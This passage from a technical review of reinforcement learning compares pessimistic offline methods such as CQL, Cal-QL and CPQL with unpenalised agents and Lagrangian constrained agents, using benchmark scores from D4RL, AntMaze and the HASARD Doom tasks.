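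CQL underestimated its return on all three datasets, but by far less than most of the other methods overestimated theirs. With a discount factor of 0.99, underestimating the return by 43 means expecting 0.43 less reward at every step, forever. The table gives only differences, so it does not show how large the underestimate was as a fraction of the return.

Taking the lowest of several estimates didn't make the agent nearly pessimistic enough here. Even with 20 networks, it overestimated its return by thousands. Adding networks didn't always help. On hopper-medium, the error was about 440 million with four networks and over a trillion with ten.

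Without the upward push on recorded actions, CQL's underestimates were between 2 and 21 times as large. In the A and B example, removing the push would lower every estimate by a further 1 per step, or 100 in total.

An estimate can be far off without much loss of return. On hopper-medium-expert, CQL underestimated its return by 43, its largest error, and still had a normalised score of 111, better than the reference expert. BEAR overestimated its return by 66 on the same dataset and scored 4. The BEAR score comes from runs in the D4RL paper, so the two BEAR figures may describe different agents. Still, the contrast fits the theoretical argument that overestimates do more harm than underestimates of a similar size.

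Kumar and colleagues also compared the estimated value of each recorded action with the highest estimate among random actions in the same state. On data from an expert hopper, BEAR's estimate for the best random action was higher than its estimate for the recorded one throughout training, by a growing margin, and its performance eventually deteriorated. CQL's estimates were generally higher for the recorded action, and its performance did not deteriorate. Keeping the policy near the data, as BEAR does, therefore does not guarantee sensible value estimates, even when the data come from an expert.

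### Attempts to make the penalty milder

Later researchers have argued that CQL's penalty is heavier than necessary. Mildly conservative Q-learning (2022) estimates the behaviour policy and uses it to assign moderate values to out-of-distribution actions, whose values CQL would push lower. Exclusively penalised Q-learning (2024) restricts the penalty to states where the data cover too few actions, so it should not penalise an action like B, which has 100,000 records.

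*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* keeps CQL's penalty but changes the target. Its agent, CPQL, adds up several consecutive recorded rewards before relying on the network's estimate of what follows. Its Q-values then describe a mixture of two policies, with weight $\lambda$ on the behaviour policy and $1-\lambda$ on the learned one. Because the mixture is closer to the data, the penalty reduces its value less. In the A and B example, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 would halve the accumulated shortfall, from 178 to 89. However, a large $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to the behaviour policy, and the paper acknowledges that performance may suffer when the data are poor.

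The same paper compares these methods by normalised score. The last column is the average over 15 datasets for three simulated robots.

| Method | hopper-medium | antmaze-large-play | Average of 15 locomotion datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 53.0 | 15.8 | 67.3 |
| Mildly conservative Q-learning | 78.4 | 2.5 | 79.2 |
| Exclusively penalised Q-learning | 100.4 | 23.8 | 79.6 |
| CPQL | 99.7 | 41.6 | 83.5 |

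All three methods were proposed as rivals to CQL, and the table comes from the team that developed CPQL. The team reran CQL on the locomotion data, mildly conservative Q-learning on AntMaze and exclusively penalised Q-learning on all the datasets.

Results on single datasets also vary a lot with who runs the baseline. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) got 78 from ordinary CQL on hopper-medium, possibly with a different version of the data. That score would erase the whole advantage of mildly conservative Q-learning on that dataset. The averages are more trustworthy, since CQL averaged 66 in *Cal-QL* over the same 15 robot and data combinations, close to the 67 in the table. An improvement of 12 to 16 points on locomotion therefore looks real. The evidence from AntMaze is less clear, because mildly conservative Q-learning did worse than CQL there.

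Higher scores are only indirect evidence that underestimation was the problem. CPQL, for example, also carries reward information back through several steps at once. That could help in AntMaze, where the only reward comes at the goal, even if the penalty had done no harm.

### When low estimates become lost return

In the earlier example, options A and B are worth 10 and 8, and a penalty of 5 on each leaves A ahead, 5 to 3. If the agent then continues learning online and tries B, it learns that B is worth 8 while its estimate of A is still close to 5. It switches to B and loses 2 each time it chooses B, until it has enough new experience of A to correct that estimate too. The penalty was harmless while it applied equally to both options, but new experience removes it from one option at a time.

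Nakamoto and colleagues found this underestimation in CQL agents that first trained offline and then continued training online (fine-tuning). In their diagnostic task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it in a container, with a distracting object nearby and a reward only for success. After offline training, CQL succeeded about half the time, and its Q-values were far below the true returns. When fine-tuning began, the Q-values jumped and performance fell, a drop that Nakamoto and colleagues call unlearning. Performance recovered as the Q-values reached the correct range.

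*Peng's Q(λ)* adds evidence that pessimism contributes to the drop. CQL agents trained with a larger $\alpha$ had a more severe drop when they switched to an ordinary online learner without a penalty.

A cautious agent with several plausible goals could make a similar mistake. Suppose its worst-case values for options A and B are 5 and 3, and the programmer then confirms that B is worth 8 without mentioning A. The agent would switch to B even if A were really worth 10. The analogy is imperfect, because one answer from a programmer would often settle the value of many options.

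The remedy of Nakamoto and colleagues is to put a floor under the estimates. They call Q-values calibrated if the learned policy's estimated value is at least the true value of some reference policy, for which they use the behaviour policy. Its value is easy to estimate from the returns in the data. Their method, Cal-QL, changes one term of the CQL penalty, replacing $Q(s,a)$ with

$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\, V^{\mu}(s)\big)$$

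where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the reference policy's value (so $\mu$ here means the reference policy). Once an estimate falls below that value, the penalty stops pushing it down.

If the behaviour policy chose A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, its value would be 8.5. The penalty would then stop lowering A at about 8.5, and the agent would not switch to B on discovering that B is worth 8. If the behaviour policy had mostly used a third option worth 2, the floor would be too low to prevent the switch. Calibration only protects the agent from switching to actions worse than the reference policy.

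### How large is the dip?

Nakamoto and colleagues show the depth of the dip only in graphs, but they report scores before and after fine-tuning. They also report cumulative regret, the average shortfall from perfect performance during fine-tuning, where 0 is ideal and 1 is complete failure.

| Task | CQL score, before → after | Cal-QL score, before → after | CQL regret | Cal-QL regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
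| Robot arm (diagnostic task) | 50 → 97 | 49 → 99 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Turning a pen with a robotic hand | 55 → 13 | 79 → 99 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| AntMaze, medium-diverse | 65 → 98 | 75 → 98 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 42 → 71 | 44 → 90 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

On the diagnostic task, the dip was temporary and did fairly little harm. The two agents' regret differed by 0.04 over 100,000 steps, equivalent to about 4,000 steps of complete failure, and both ended up almost perfect.

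On the pen task, CQL lost 42 points and had not regained them after 300,000 steps. Over-pessimism is probably not the whole reason, because an agent with no offline training or penalty, which learned from the old and new data together, reached only 17. Cal-QL also started 24 points ahead of CQL, so the difference in their regret includes more than CQL's drop.

In these experiments, agents trained offline with CQL got worse when the penalty was dropped at the start of fine-tuning, falling from an average of 42 to 29.

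The dip depends on how broad the data is. The standard AntMaze datasets cover many routes, and CQL had no dip there. Cal-QL's floor was hardly ever active on these datasets because the estimates were already above it. Nakamoto and colleagues also made a narrow dataset in which a scripted controller always walked the robot from the same start to the same goal. On this dataset, CQL's Q-values were much too low, and its performance dropped when fine-tuning began and never recovered. Cal-QL's performance did not drop.

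Calibration did not help on the locomotion tasks. CQL's average score rose from 66 to 96 and Cal-QL's from 60 to 90, and CQL had slightly lower regret (0.12 versus 0.17).

### What happens without the old data

In those experiments, the agents kept training on a mixture of old and new data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, removed the old data at the start of fine-tuning, as developers usually do with other kinds of models. On kitchen-partial, where a robot arm must complete four household subtasks, CQL's success rate fell to nearly 0 per cent and did not recover. If it started near the 71 that Nakamoto and colleagues measured for CQL on this task, it fell by about 70 points. Cal-QL also dropped, then recovered, but hardly improved on its offline performance.

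Zhou and colleagues also tried including old data as 5, 10 or 25 per cent of each training batch. The smaller that share, the further Cal-QL's Q-values on the old data diverged and the worse it performed. Its errors on the new data stayed small, so monitoring only those errors would not have revealed the problem.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation starts with the first online experience, which leads to state-action pairs that the offline data did not cover. Pessimistic training gave those pairs low values, and the low estimates spread because the agent now uses them as targets for its new experience. If the agent also keeps the CQL penalty, it keeps lowering the values of most actions, because the few new episodes do not include them. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. By the time the Q-values recover, the policy has lost what it learned offline. Cal-QL's floor on the values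 during offline training does not prevent this.

Pessimistic values are only part of the problem. Implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating the values of out-of-distribution actions, failed on kitchen-partial as badly as CQL. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the mismatch between the old and new data, which would affect any agent that stops training on the old data.

Their remedy is a short warm-up. The agent runs its offline policy for 5,000 steps without changing it, then trains on the new experience with an ordinary online learner that has no pessimistic penalty. Its performance still dipped at first but recovered quickly, and it generally learned as fast as or faster than methods that kept all the old data. Agents without the warm-up performed worse or much less consistently. Removing the penalty also helped, since agents with the same starting policy, Q-values and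 number of warm-up steps learned significantly more slowly when fine-tuned with Cal-QL, which keeps the penalty.

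## How much return is lost as the penalty on uncertainty rises?

The benchmark scores that Kumar and colleagues published with CQL in 2020 show roughly how much return an offline agent loses if it uses no pessimism, or if it only imitates its data.

In these experiments, CQL added a penalty for unfamiliar actions to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for agents that can experiment. On halfcheetah-medium, SAC scored −4.3, worse than a random policy, while plain imitation of the recorded actions scored 36.1 and CQL 44.4. On hopper-random-expert, which mixes random and expert behaviour, SAC scored 5.6, imitation 10.1 and CQL 110.5.

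The table gives average normalised scores for each kind of data, over three simulated robots.

| Data | SAC (no penalty) | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 18 | 5 |
| Medium | −1 | 61 | 24 |
| Mixed (later called medium-replay) | 1 | 41 | 21 |
| Medium-expert | 2 | 91 | 53 |
| Random-expert | 20 | 98 | 4 |
| Expert | −1 | 123 | 114 |
| All 18 datasets | 6 | 72 | 37 |

SAC did almost as well as CQL on random data, because a random policy tries a wide range of actions and so leaves fewer untried actions for an unpenalised agent to overestimate. On expert data, imitation did almost as well as CQL because there was little to improve on. Pessimism gave the largest gains over both alternatives when the data mixed random and expert behaviour.

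The SAC and imitation scores come from the D4RL paper, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the penalty's effect. Two of the datasets for walker2d, a two-legged robot, also have identical baseline scores in every column, which looks like a copying error. Leaving both out changes the overall averages by at most about 3 points.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect imitation to fall behind. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, assume that no return exceeds 1 and let $C^*$ be the most by which the best policy's frequency for any state-action pair exceeds its frequency in the data. Their bound on the loss from imitation contains the term

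$$\frac{(C^*-1)\,H}{2}$$

where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective number of steps. If $C^*$ is 1.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, this term is 0.5, or half of the highest possible return, and more data does not reduce it. Their bound for a pessimistic learner shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. If the data come from the best policy itself, $C^*$ is 1, the term disappears, and no method can improve much on imitation without further assumptions.

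The penalty's effect also depends on the amount of data. Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on five Atari games by adding its penalty to an algorithm called QR-DQN. With 1 per cent of the experience that an earlier agent had collected, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert and QR-DQN scored 384. With 10 per cent, the scores were 13,856 and 7,091. On Asterix, CQL led by 592 to 166 with 1 per cent of the data but trailed by 156 to 189 with 10 per cent. Five games are too few to establish a general rule, but the results fit the theory that an uncertainty penalty should shrink as data accumulate.

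These figures are no longer a fair estimate of what an agent loses without a penalty, because newer agents have other ways to control overestimation.

### An agent that works without a penalty

Ni and colleagues built such an agent and then added increasingly strong penalties. No other published experiment comes as close to directly measuring how return changes with pessimism.

Their agent uses the recorded data to learn an ensemble of models that each predict the next state and reward. To practise, it starts from a recorded situation, picks a model at random and uses it to simulate what happens next. Because the agent practises in many models that fit the data and remembers what has happened so far in an episode, it can learn to work out which kind of environment it is in and adapt.

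The imagined futures, called rollouts, are long, and their length controls overestimation. After a rollout of $H$ steps, the target for the first action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{j+1} + \gamma^H Q$$

where $\hat r_{j+1}$ is a predicted reward and $Q$ is the agent's estimate of everything that follows the rollout. Suppose this estimate is 100 too high and the discount factor is 0.99. After one step, the error raises the target by 99. After 64 steps it raises the target by 53, and after 512 steps by only 0.6. The agent has in effect replaced a value estimate that it cannot check with rewards that its model predicts.

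The model's errors can accumulate over a long rollout, so Ni and colleagues stop one when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. They also normalise the signals inside each model to keep its predictions from growing out of control. In most of their tasks, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the dataset.

A stricter stopping rule lowered the average score on the D4RL locomotion tasks from 80.1 to 22.5. The rule ended rollouts at the level of disagreement that 90 per cent of the recorded data stay below. Rollouts then lasted about 1 to 10 steps, and the value estimates were far too high. Removing the penalty is therefore safe only if something else prevents overestimation.

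By "no penalty", Ni and colleagues mean only that they do not deliberately lower the value of uncertain actions. The agent still uses the lower of two value estimates when it computes a target, which can lead to mild underestimation. It also learns from a mixture of recorded and imagined experience, and they describe a large share of recorded experience as a soft form of regularisation.

### The penalty sweep

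For the sweep, Ni and colleagues subtracted

$$\lambda \,\frac{U(s,a)}{\bar U}$$

from each imagined reward, where $U(s,a)$ is the disagreement among the models and $\bar U$ is its average over the recorded data. At $\lambda = 1$, an action of average uncertainty loses 1 unit of reward, and an action ten times as uncertain loses 10. For comparison, the reference expert on HalfCheetah earns about 12 units per step.

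The experiments covered five settings on four groups of tasks. NeoRL contains datasets for the same three robots as the D4RL locomotion tasks, but recorded from policies that varied their actions less. The Adroit tasks involve a robotic hand.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | D4RL locomotion (12 tasks) | NeoRL locomotion (9) | Adroit (3) | AntMaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
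| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

On D4RL locomotion, light penalties left the average score almost unchanged. A penalty of 1 lowered it by 7 points, and a penalty of 5 lowered it by 23, more than a quarter of the score. On NeoRL, even the lightest penalty lowered the score by 3 points, and the heaviest lowered it by 22.

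The other two columns are harder to interpret. On AntMaze, the lightest penalty reduced the score from 43 to 5, but the heaviest reduced it only to 12. If pessimism itself caused the loss, a heavier penalty should have caused a larger one. LEQ, a pessimistic method that also learns a model, averaged 64.9 across all six mazes, so pessimism doesn't rule out good performance there. The penalty probably interfered with something specific to this agent.

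The Adroit and AntMaze averages also leave out the tasks on which the unpenalised agent scored about zero. A penalty could not have lowered those scores but might have raised them, so leaving them out favours the unpenalised agent.

### What the averages hide

The flat start of the D4RL column conceals large effects in both directions. Splitting the 12 tasks by type of data gives these averages:

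| Penalty $\lambda$ | Random (3 tasks) | Medium-replay (3) | Medium and medium-expert (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 94 | 97 |
| 0.04 | 39 | 90 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 36 | 87 | 99 |
| 1 | 25 | 82 | 93 |
| 5 | 7 | 51 | 86 |

The heaviest penalty removed about four fifths of the score on random data and nearly half on medium-replay data, but only an eighth on the other data. An agent that stays close to its data loses little if the data already contain good behaviour, but acts almost at random if a random policy produced them. The agents with the heaviest penalty scored 1.2 on halfcheetah-random and 0.0 on walker2d-random.

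The pattern also holds outside these 12 tasks. Ni and colleagues report that heavy penalties significantly reduced performance on 6 of the 8 low-quality datasets in the sweep and hardly affected performance on the medium-expert datasets.

On some tasks, agents scored higher with a penalty than without one. On hopper-medium, the best penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On pen-human, where the agent learns from a few human demonstrations to turn a pen, the best penalty raised the score from 20.8 to 35.9. On hopper-random, a penalty of 0.04 raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2. This improvement is less certain because the scores of the six unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 28.5, which is more than their average.

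Each of these three tasks needed a different penalty, so no single penalty achieves all the gains. The best single penalty raised the D4RL average by 0.3 points. Choosing the best penalty separately for hopper-medium and hopper-random, and using no penalty on the other ten tasks, would have raised it by 6.3 points, to 86.4. The larger gain is probably somewhat overstated, because picking the best of several noisy results inflates the score.

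### How far to trust the sweep

The sweep changes only the penalty, but one weakness is that Ni and colleagues tuned two of the agent's other settings with the penalty at zero. They tuned these settings, a learning rate and the share of recorded experience, for each dataset and then kept them fixed as they raised the penalty.

The sweep probably overstates the loss from pessimism, because it adds a penalty to an agent tuned to work without one. A penalised agent might do better with different settings. For example, a large share of recorded experience already restrains the agent, so a smaller share might work better when a penalty restrains it too. The size of the overstatement is unknown, because retuning the agent for every penalty would have required many more training runs.

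The tuning also used information that an offline agent wouldn't have. Ni and colleagues tried up to 15 combinations of the two settings on each D4RL locomotion dataset, ran the resulting policies in the true environment and reported the best. They note that this is common practice and that the methods they compare with do the same. Their figures therefore show what each kind of agent can achieve when someone has found good settings by testing them in the true environment.

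### Which datasets favour an agent without a penalty?

Ni and colleagues also compared their agent with published results from pessimistic methods on 33 datasets. They grouped the datasets by quality, meaning how well the behaviour policy performed, and by data coverage, meaning how much of the range of states and actions the data include.

| Data | Datasets | Unpenalised agent among the best |
|---|---|---|
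| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate data coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow data coverage | 15 | 3 |

The unpenalised agent did best where the recorded behaviour was poor or varied, which fits the paper's slot-machine example. It is less suited to narrow data from a fairly good policy, because the models then have little data on what happens away from the recorded path, and leaving that path is likely to make things worse.

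Here, "among the best" means that a statistical test found no significant difference from the highest-scoring method. An agent meets this standard more easily if its results vary a lot between runs, as the unpenalised agent's often did. On walker2d-medium-replay, for instance, it had the highest average, 99.3, but its standard deviation over six runs was 19.3, while most of its rivals had standard deviations below 8. It had the highest average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant.

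The best pessimistic methods are still ahead on average in every group of tasks.

| Tasks | Unpenalised agent | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 35.2 (ReBRAC) |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

These differences show that a well-designed pessimistic agent need not earn less return than the best current agent that has no penalty. They don't isolate the effect of pessimism, because the methods also differ in their models, networks and length of training. The large losses at the bottom of the sweep come from too much pessimism, and a developer who can tune the penalty would avoid most of them.

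### Posterior sampling

A second recent agent supports part of this picture. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also train an agent in an ensemble of models without subtracting an uncertainty penalty. They reweight the models during training. A model $T$ gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{-\beta F(T)}$$

where $F(T)$ is the average squared difference between the agent's current Q-values and the targets that the model implies. The agent thus practises mostly in models that agree with its own value estimates. This is a weaker test than agreement with the data, since a model and a value estimate can be wrong in the same way. With ten models and $\beta = 1$, the weights were often so uneven that the agent effectively used only one or two of them on the HalfCheetah tasks.

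Lin and colleagues' posterior-sampling agent averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL locomotion datasets. The best pessimistic method in their comparison, PMDB, averaged 88.2, and CQL averaged 73.7. The 3-point lead over PMDB is modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.06. Lin and colleagues did not compare their agent with VIPO. On the 12 datasets that Ni and colleagues used, the two practically tie, with the posterior-sampling agent averaging 84.0 and VIPO 83.6.

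Its advantage over PMDB came mainly from medium, medium-replay and full-replay data (everything recorded while a policy trained to a high level). On random data, both scored about 31 and Ni and colleagues' agent averaged 32, so avoiding a penalty brought no clear gain on the data where heavy penalties did the most harm.

Lin and colleagues call their method free of pessimism, but it still penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy, which they describe as the behaviour policy. It also limits how far the policy may change in each update. Under Buckman and colleagues' definition, the penalty would count as a proximal method, and therefore as a kind of pessimism.

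This restraint mattered most when the data were narrow. Without it, the agent's score fell by 79 per cent on walker2d-expert, from about 110 to about 23, but by only 5 to 9 per cent on the three medium-replay datasets. Both teams' results suggest that an agent can do without an uncertainty penalty, but that on narrow data it needs something else to keep it near the recorded behaviour.

### How sensitive is CQL to its penalty?

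CQL's $\alpha$ multiplies a penalty for choosing differently from the behaviour policy, so it isn't comparable to the $\lambda$ in the sweep. For both, though, the practical question is how much return an agent loses when the value is set badly.

*Peng's Q(λ)* cites three earlier studies that found that small changes in $\alpha$ produce large differences in CQL's score. In its own test on the walker2d datasets, CQL's score also varied strongly with $\alpha$. CPQL, the variant that uses several recorded rewards before relying on an estimate, scored higher and varied less. The paper shows these results only as curves for one robot, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

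This is partly because CPQL's targets rely more on recorded rewards, so the penalty has less overestimation to correct and a small $\alpha$ is enough. CQL needs a larger $\alpha$, so its range of safe settings is narrower.

The theory in *Peng's Q(λ)* supports the same conclusion. Its bound on the loss has two parts. The first grows with $\lambda$, the weight on the behaviour policy, and with the distance between that policy and the best one. The second grows with $\alpha(1-\lambda)$, so at a $\lambda$ of 0.5, raising $\alpha$ adds about half as much to the bound as it would for CQL, other things being equal.

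The bound is far too loose to predict actual scores. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the two policies differ in 10 per cent of their choices. The first part of the bound alone is then 1,000, although the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200.

CPQL still needs tuning, because the best value of $\lambda$ depends on how good the recorded behaviour is. The quality of that behaviour is easier to learn from the data than the right $\alpha$, since the data include the returns that the behaviour policy earned.

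Kumar and colleagues had their algorithm adjust $\alpha$ automatically on the robot tasks. This kind of adjustment keeps the penalised quantity near a target, so someone has to choose the target instead of $\alpha$.

### Choosing a penalty without the true return

In a benchmark, researchers can train an agent with each of five penalties, run all five policies in the simulator and keep the best. A hospital can't do this, so it has to choose among the five using only its treatment records, a problem called offline policy selection.

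The agents' own value estimates are a poor guide to return, because the penalty changes them. If two agents learn the same policy but one has a heavier penalty, that agent's estimate is lower even though both earn the same return. Ranking agents by estimated value also favors those that overestimate. On hopper-medium-expert, an agent that used the lower of two value estimates, as SAC normally does, overestimated its return by 3.7 million. It would rank first by estimated value, but SAC's actual score on that dataset was 1.6, and CQL's was 111.

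Testing the policies in a learned model of the world avoids this problem but introduces a related one. The model is least reliable where data are sparse, and agents with lighter penalties are more likely to go there. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the models consistently predicted higher returns than the policy earned. The ranking is still correct if the overestimate is the same for every policy, but if it is larger for less cautious policies, the ranking favours too little pessimism.

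Another standard technique is to hold back part of the data for testing. This works well for a classifier because the held-back cases resemble the ones it will see in use. An offline agent's held-back records come from the same behaviour policy as its training records, so they have the same gaps. If every record is of the first slot machine, no split of the records can show whether the second one is better, and the best penalty depends on that.

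A few real trials would help, but with so few, imitation may be the better choice. Kumar and colleagues' 2022 comparison of imitation and offline learning cites a study by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, which found that imitation does better when developers can test only a few policies. An offline learner can reach higher scores, but mainly after developers have tried many settings. Kumar and colleagues suspect that earlier studies disagreed about which approach is better because they tuned differently.

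Offline selection was still an open problem in 2026. Ni and colleagues leave it to future work and, citing 2025 work by Fellows and colleagues, suggest testing candidate policies in the models their agent has already learned. This would at least average each policy's results over several plausible environments, but the results would still depend on how much probability the ensemble assigns to environments where the untried actions are good.

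A developer who can't measure the true return might add a light penalty as a precaution, but its effect depends on the task. On the 12 D4RL locomotion tasks, penalties of 0.04 and 0.2 changed the average score by no more than 0.3 points, and they would have given some protection on tasks like hopper-random. On AntMaze, the same penalties reduced the agent's score of 43 by about 40 points, and the developer would have discovered the loss only by running the agent.

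## How much reward do constrained agents give up?

A developer who can't measure an agent's true return has no reliable way to choose a penalty by hand. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead sets a limit on the cost, and training adjusts the penalty to keep the agent within that limit. The developer still can't tell from the limit how much reward the agent will lose. In the experiments below, the loss ranges from none of the reward to all of it.

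### The Lagrangian method

In a constrained Markov decision process, let $J_r(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, $J_c(\pi)$ its total expected cost and $d$ the limit. The agent should then solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit, as in the definition in *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Each limit applies to the average cost, so a policy may exceed it in some episodes if it stays far enough below it in others.

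The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price. It gives the agent the objective

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. (In earlier sections, $\lambda$ was the weight of an uncertainty penalty.) Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy for a while as if every unit of cost took away $\lambda$ units of reward. The algorithm then compares the policy's cost with the limit and adjusts the price, with a small step size $\eta$:

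$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Excess cost raises the price, and an unused allowance lowers it, though never below zero.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route through a crowd, which earns 10 per trip but causes 4 collisions per 100 trips, or a long, empty route, which earns 6 and causes none. The limit is 1 collision per 100 trips. The best permitted policy takes the short route on a quarter of trips and earns 7 on average. With a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ for each collision per 100 trips, the short route is worth $10 - 4 = 6$, the same as the long one. At any lower penalty the robot would always take the short route, and at any higher penalty it would always take the long one, so $\lambda = 1$ is the only penalty at which it could mix the two.

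This price is also the marginal loss of reward from tightening the limit. If the limit falls from 1 to 0.5, the robot can take the short route on only an eighth of its trips, and its average reward falls from 7 to 6.5. That loss of 0.5 is the price times the reduction in the limit.

The general argument is short. Let $V(d)$ be the best reward possible under limit $d$, and let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier at the optimum. At that price, no policy has a higher net value than the best permitted one, so every policy satisfies

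$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda^* J_c(\pi) \;\le\; V(d) - \lambda^* d$$

A policy that meets the tighter limit $d - \varepsilon$ has a cost of at most $d - \varepsilon$. Its reward is therefore at most $V(d) - \lambda^*\varepsilon$. Tightening the limit by $\varepsilon$ loses at least $\lambda^*\varepsilon$, and by the same reasoning, loosening it by $\varepsilon$ gains at most $\lambda^*\varepsilon$. (The argument assumes that the agent may choose between policies at random, as the robot does with its routes.)

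So each further cut of the same size to the limit loses at least as much reward as the one before. If we add a side street that earns 9 and causes 1 collision per 100 trips, the robot always takes it under a limit of 1. Tightening the limit to 0.5 forces the robot onto the long route half the time and lowers its reward by 1.5. Loosening the limit to 1.5 lets it take the short route on one trip in six and raises its reward by only 0.17.

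### Intrinsic and algorithmic loss

Without a limit, the robot earns a reward of 10. With the limit of 1, it can earn at most 9. The difference of 1 is the intrinsic loss, which no improvement in training can remove. A robot that never discovers the side street earns only 7, which is 2 less than the best permitted policy would earn. This gap between the best permitted policy and the one the agent learned is the algorithmic loss.

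Nobody knows the best policies for the tasks in the experiments, so researchers usually compare a constrained agent with an unconstrained one that they have also trained. The unconstrained agent has its own shortfall from the best possible reward. What they measure is therefore

$$\text{intrinsic loss} + \text{algorithmic loss} - \text{shortfall of the unconstrained agent}$$

and it can be negative. It is still possible to show that an algorithmic loss has at least a certain size. If another agent or a human earns more within the same limit, the best permitted policy must earn at least that much. The intrinsic loss is harder to establish, because a failure to find a better permitted policy doesn't prove that there is none.

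The Lagrangian method can cause an algorithmic loss even in the two-route problem. Suppose the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The robot takes the short route, which exceeds the collision limit by 3, so each update raises the multiplier by 0.3 until it passes 1. The robot then switches to the long route, which is 1 below the limit, and each update lowers the multiplier by 0.1 until the robot switches back. It takes the short route about a quarter of the time, which is correct on average. But whenever training stops, the developer is left with a policy that either causes four times the allowed number of collisions or is more cautious than necessary. A neural network's policy changes more gradually, but it can still swing between exceeding the limit and being too cautious as the multiplier rises and falls.

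The standard agent of this kind, PPO-Lagrangian, dates from Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019. In 2023, GUARD compared eight constrained and unconstrained algorithms under the same conditions. Zhao and colleagues note that its Lagrangian agent has no theoretical guarantee of meeting the limit. Some alternatives use no penalty. A safety layer, for example, replaces the agent's proposed action with the nearest one that it predicts to be safe.

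### Losses in a first-person game

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested constrained agents on six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only the first-person view. The unconstrained agent used PPO, a common algorithm that ignores costs. PPO-PID is a version of PPO-Lagrangian whose penalty weight also depends on how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how fast the cost is changing, which dampens the swings.

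The table gives average rewards on the easiest level, with costs in brackets. The human column shows rewards only.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 (109) | 7.5 (52) | 9.0 (50) | 18.6 |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.6 (173) | 42.4 (52) | 45.2 (51) | 57.1 |
| Remedy Rush | 50.8 (52) | 36.4 (5.3) | 38.2 (4.9) | 51.0 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 (41) | 29.1 (5.6) | 43.3 (5.0) | 42.3 |
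| Precipice Plunge | 243 (476) | 147 (45) | 232 (44) | 243 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 (14) | 21.5 (5.6) | 26.5 (5.3) | 31.5 |

In Volcanic Venture, the agent jumps between platforms to collect items and incurs a cost for touching lava. PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 42.4, 18 per cent less than PPO's 51.6. In Collateral Damage, the agent fires rockets at distant enemies and incurs a cost for every neutral character it kills, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 63 per cent less than PPO. Its average loss over the six tasks was 33 per cent. PPO-PID lost 17 per cent on average and had slightly lower costs on every task. Nearly half of PPO-Lagrangian's loss therefore came from the algorithm rather than the constraint, and the true share may be higher, since PPO-PID is unlikely to have found the best permitted policies either.

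In Precipice Plunge, the agent earns reward for descending into a cave and incurs a cost for the health it loses in falls. PPO jumped and earned 243. The human player earned the same, which is probably the reward for reaching the bottom of the cave, so PPO was probably close to the maximum. Another agent, which subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1, earned 238 with a cost of only 0.7. It therefore avoided nearly all the damage while losing about 2 per cent of PPO's reward, which suggests that almost all of PPO-Lagrangian's 40 per cent loss came from the algorithm.

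In Collateral Damage, most of the loss looks intrinsic to the task. PPO-PID and the human both earned a little over half as much reward as PPO. The rockets take time to arrive and explode over a wide area, so a careful player has to wait for a clear shot. PPO killed 35 more enemies than PPO-PID, but also 36 more neutral characters. A player with much better aim might still reduce the loss.

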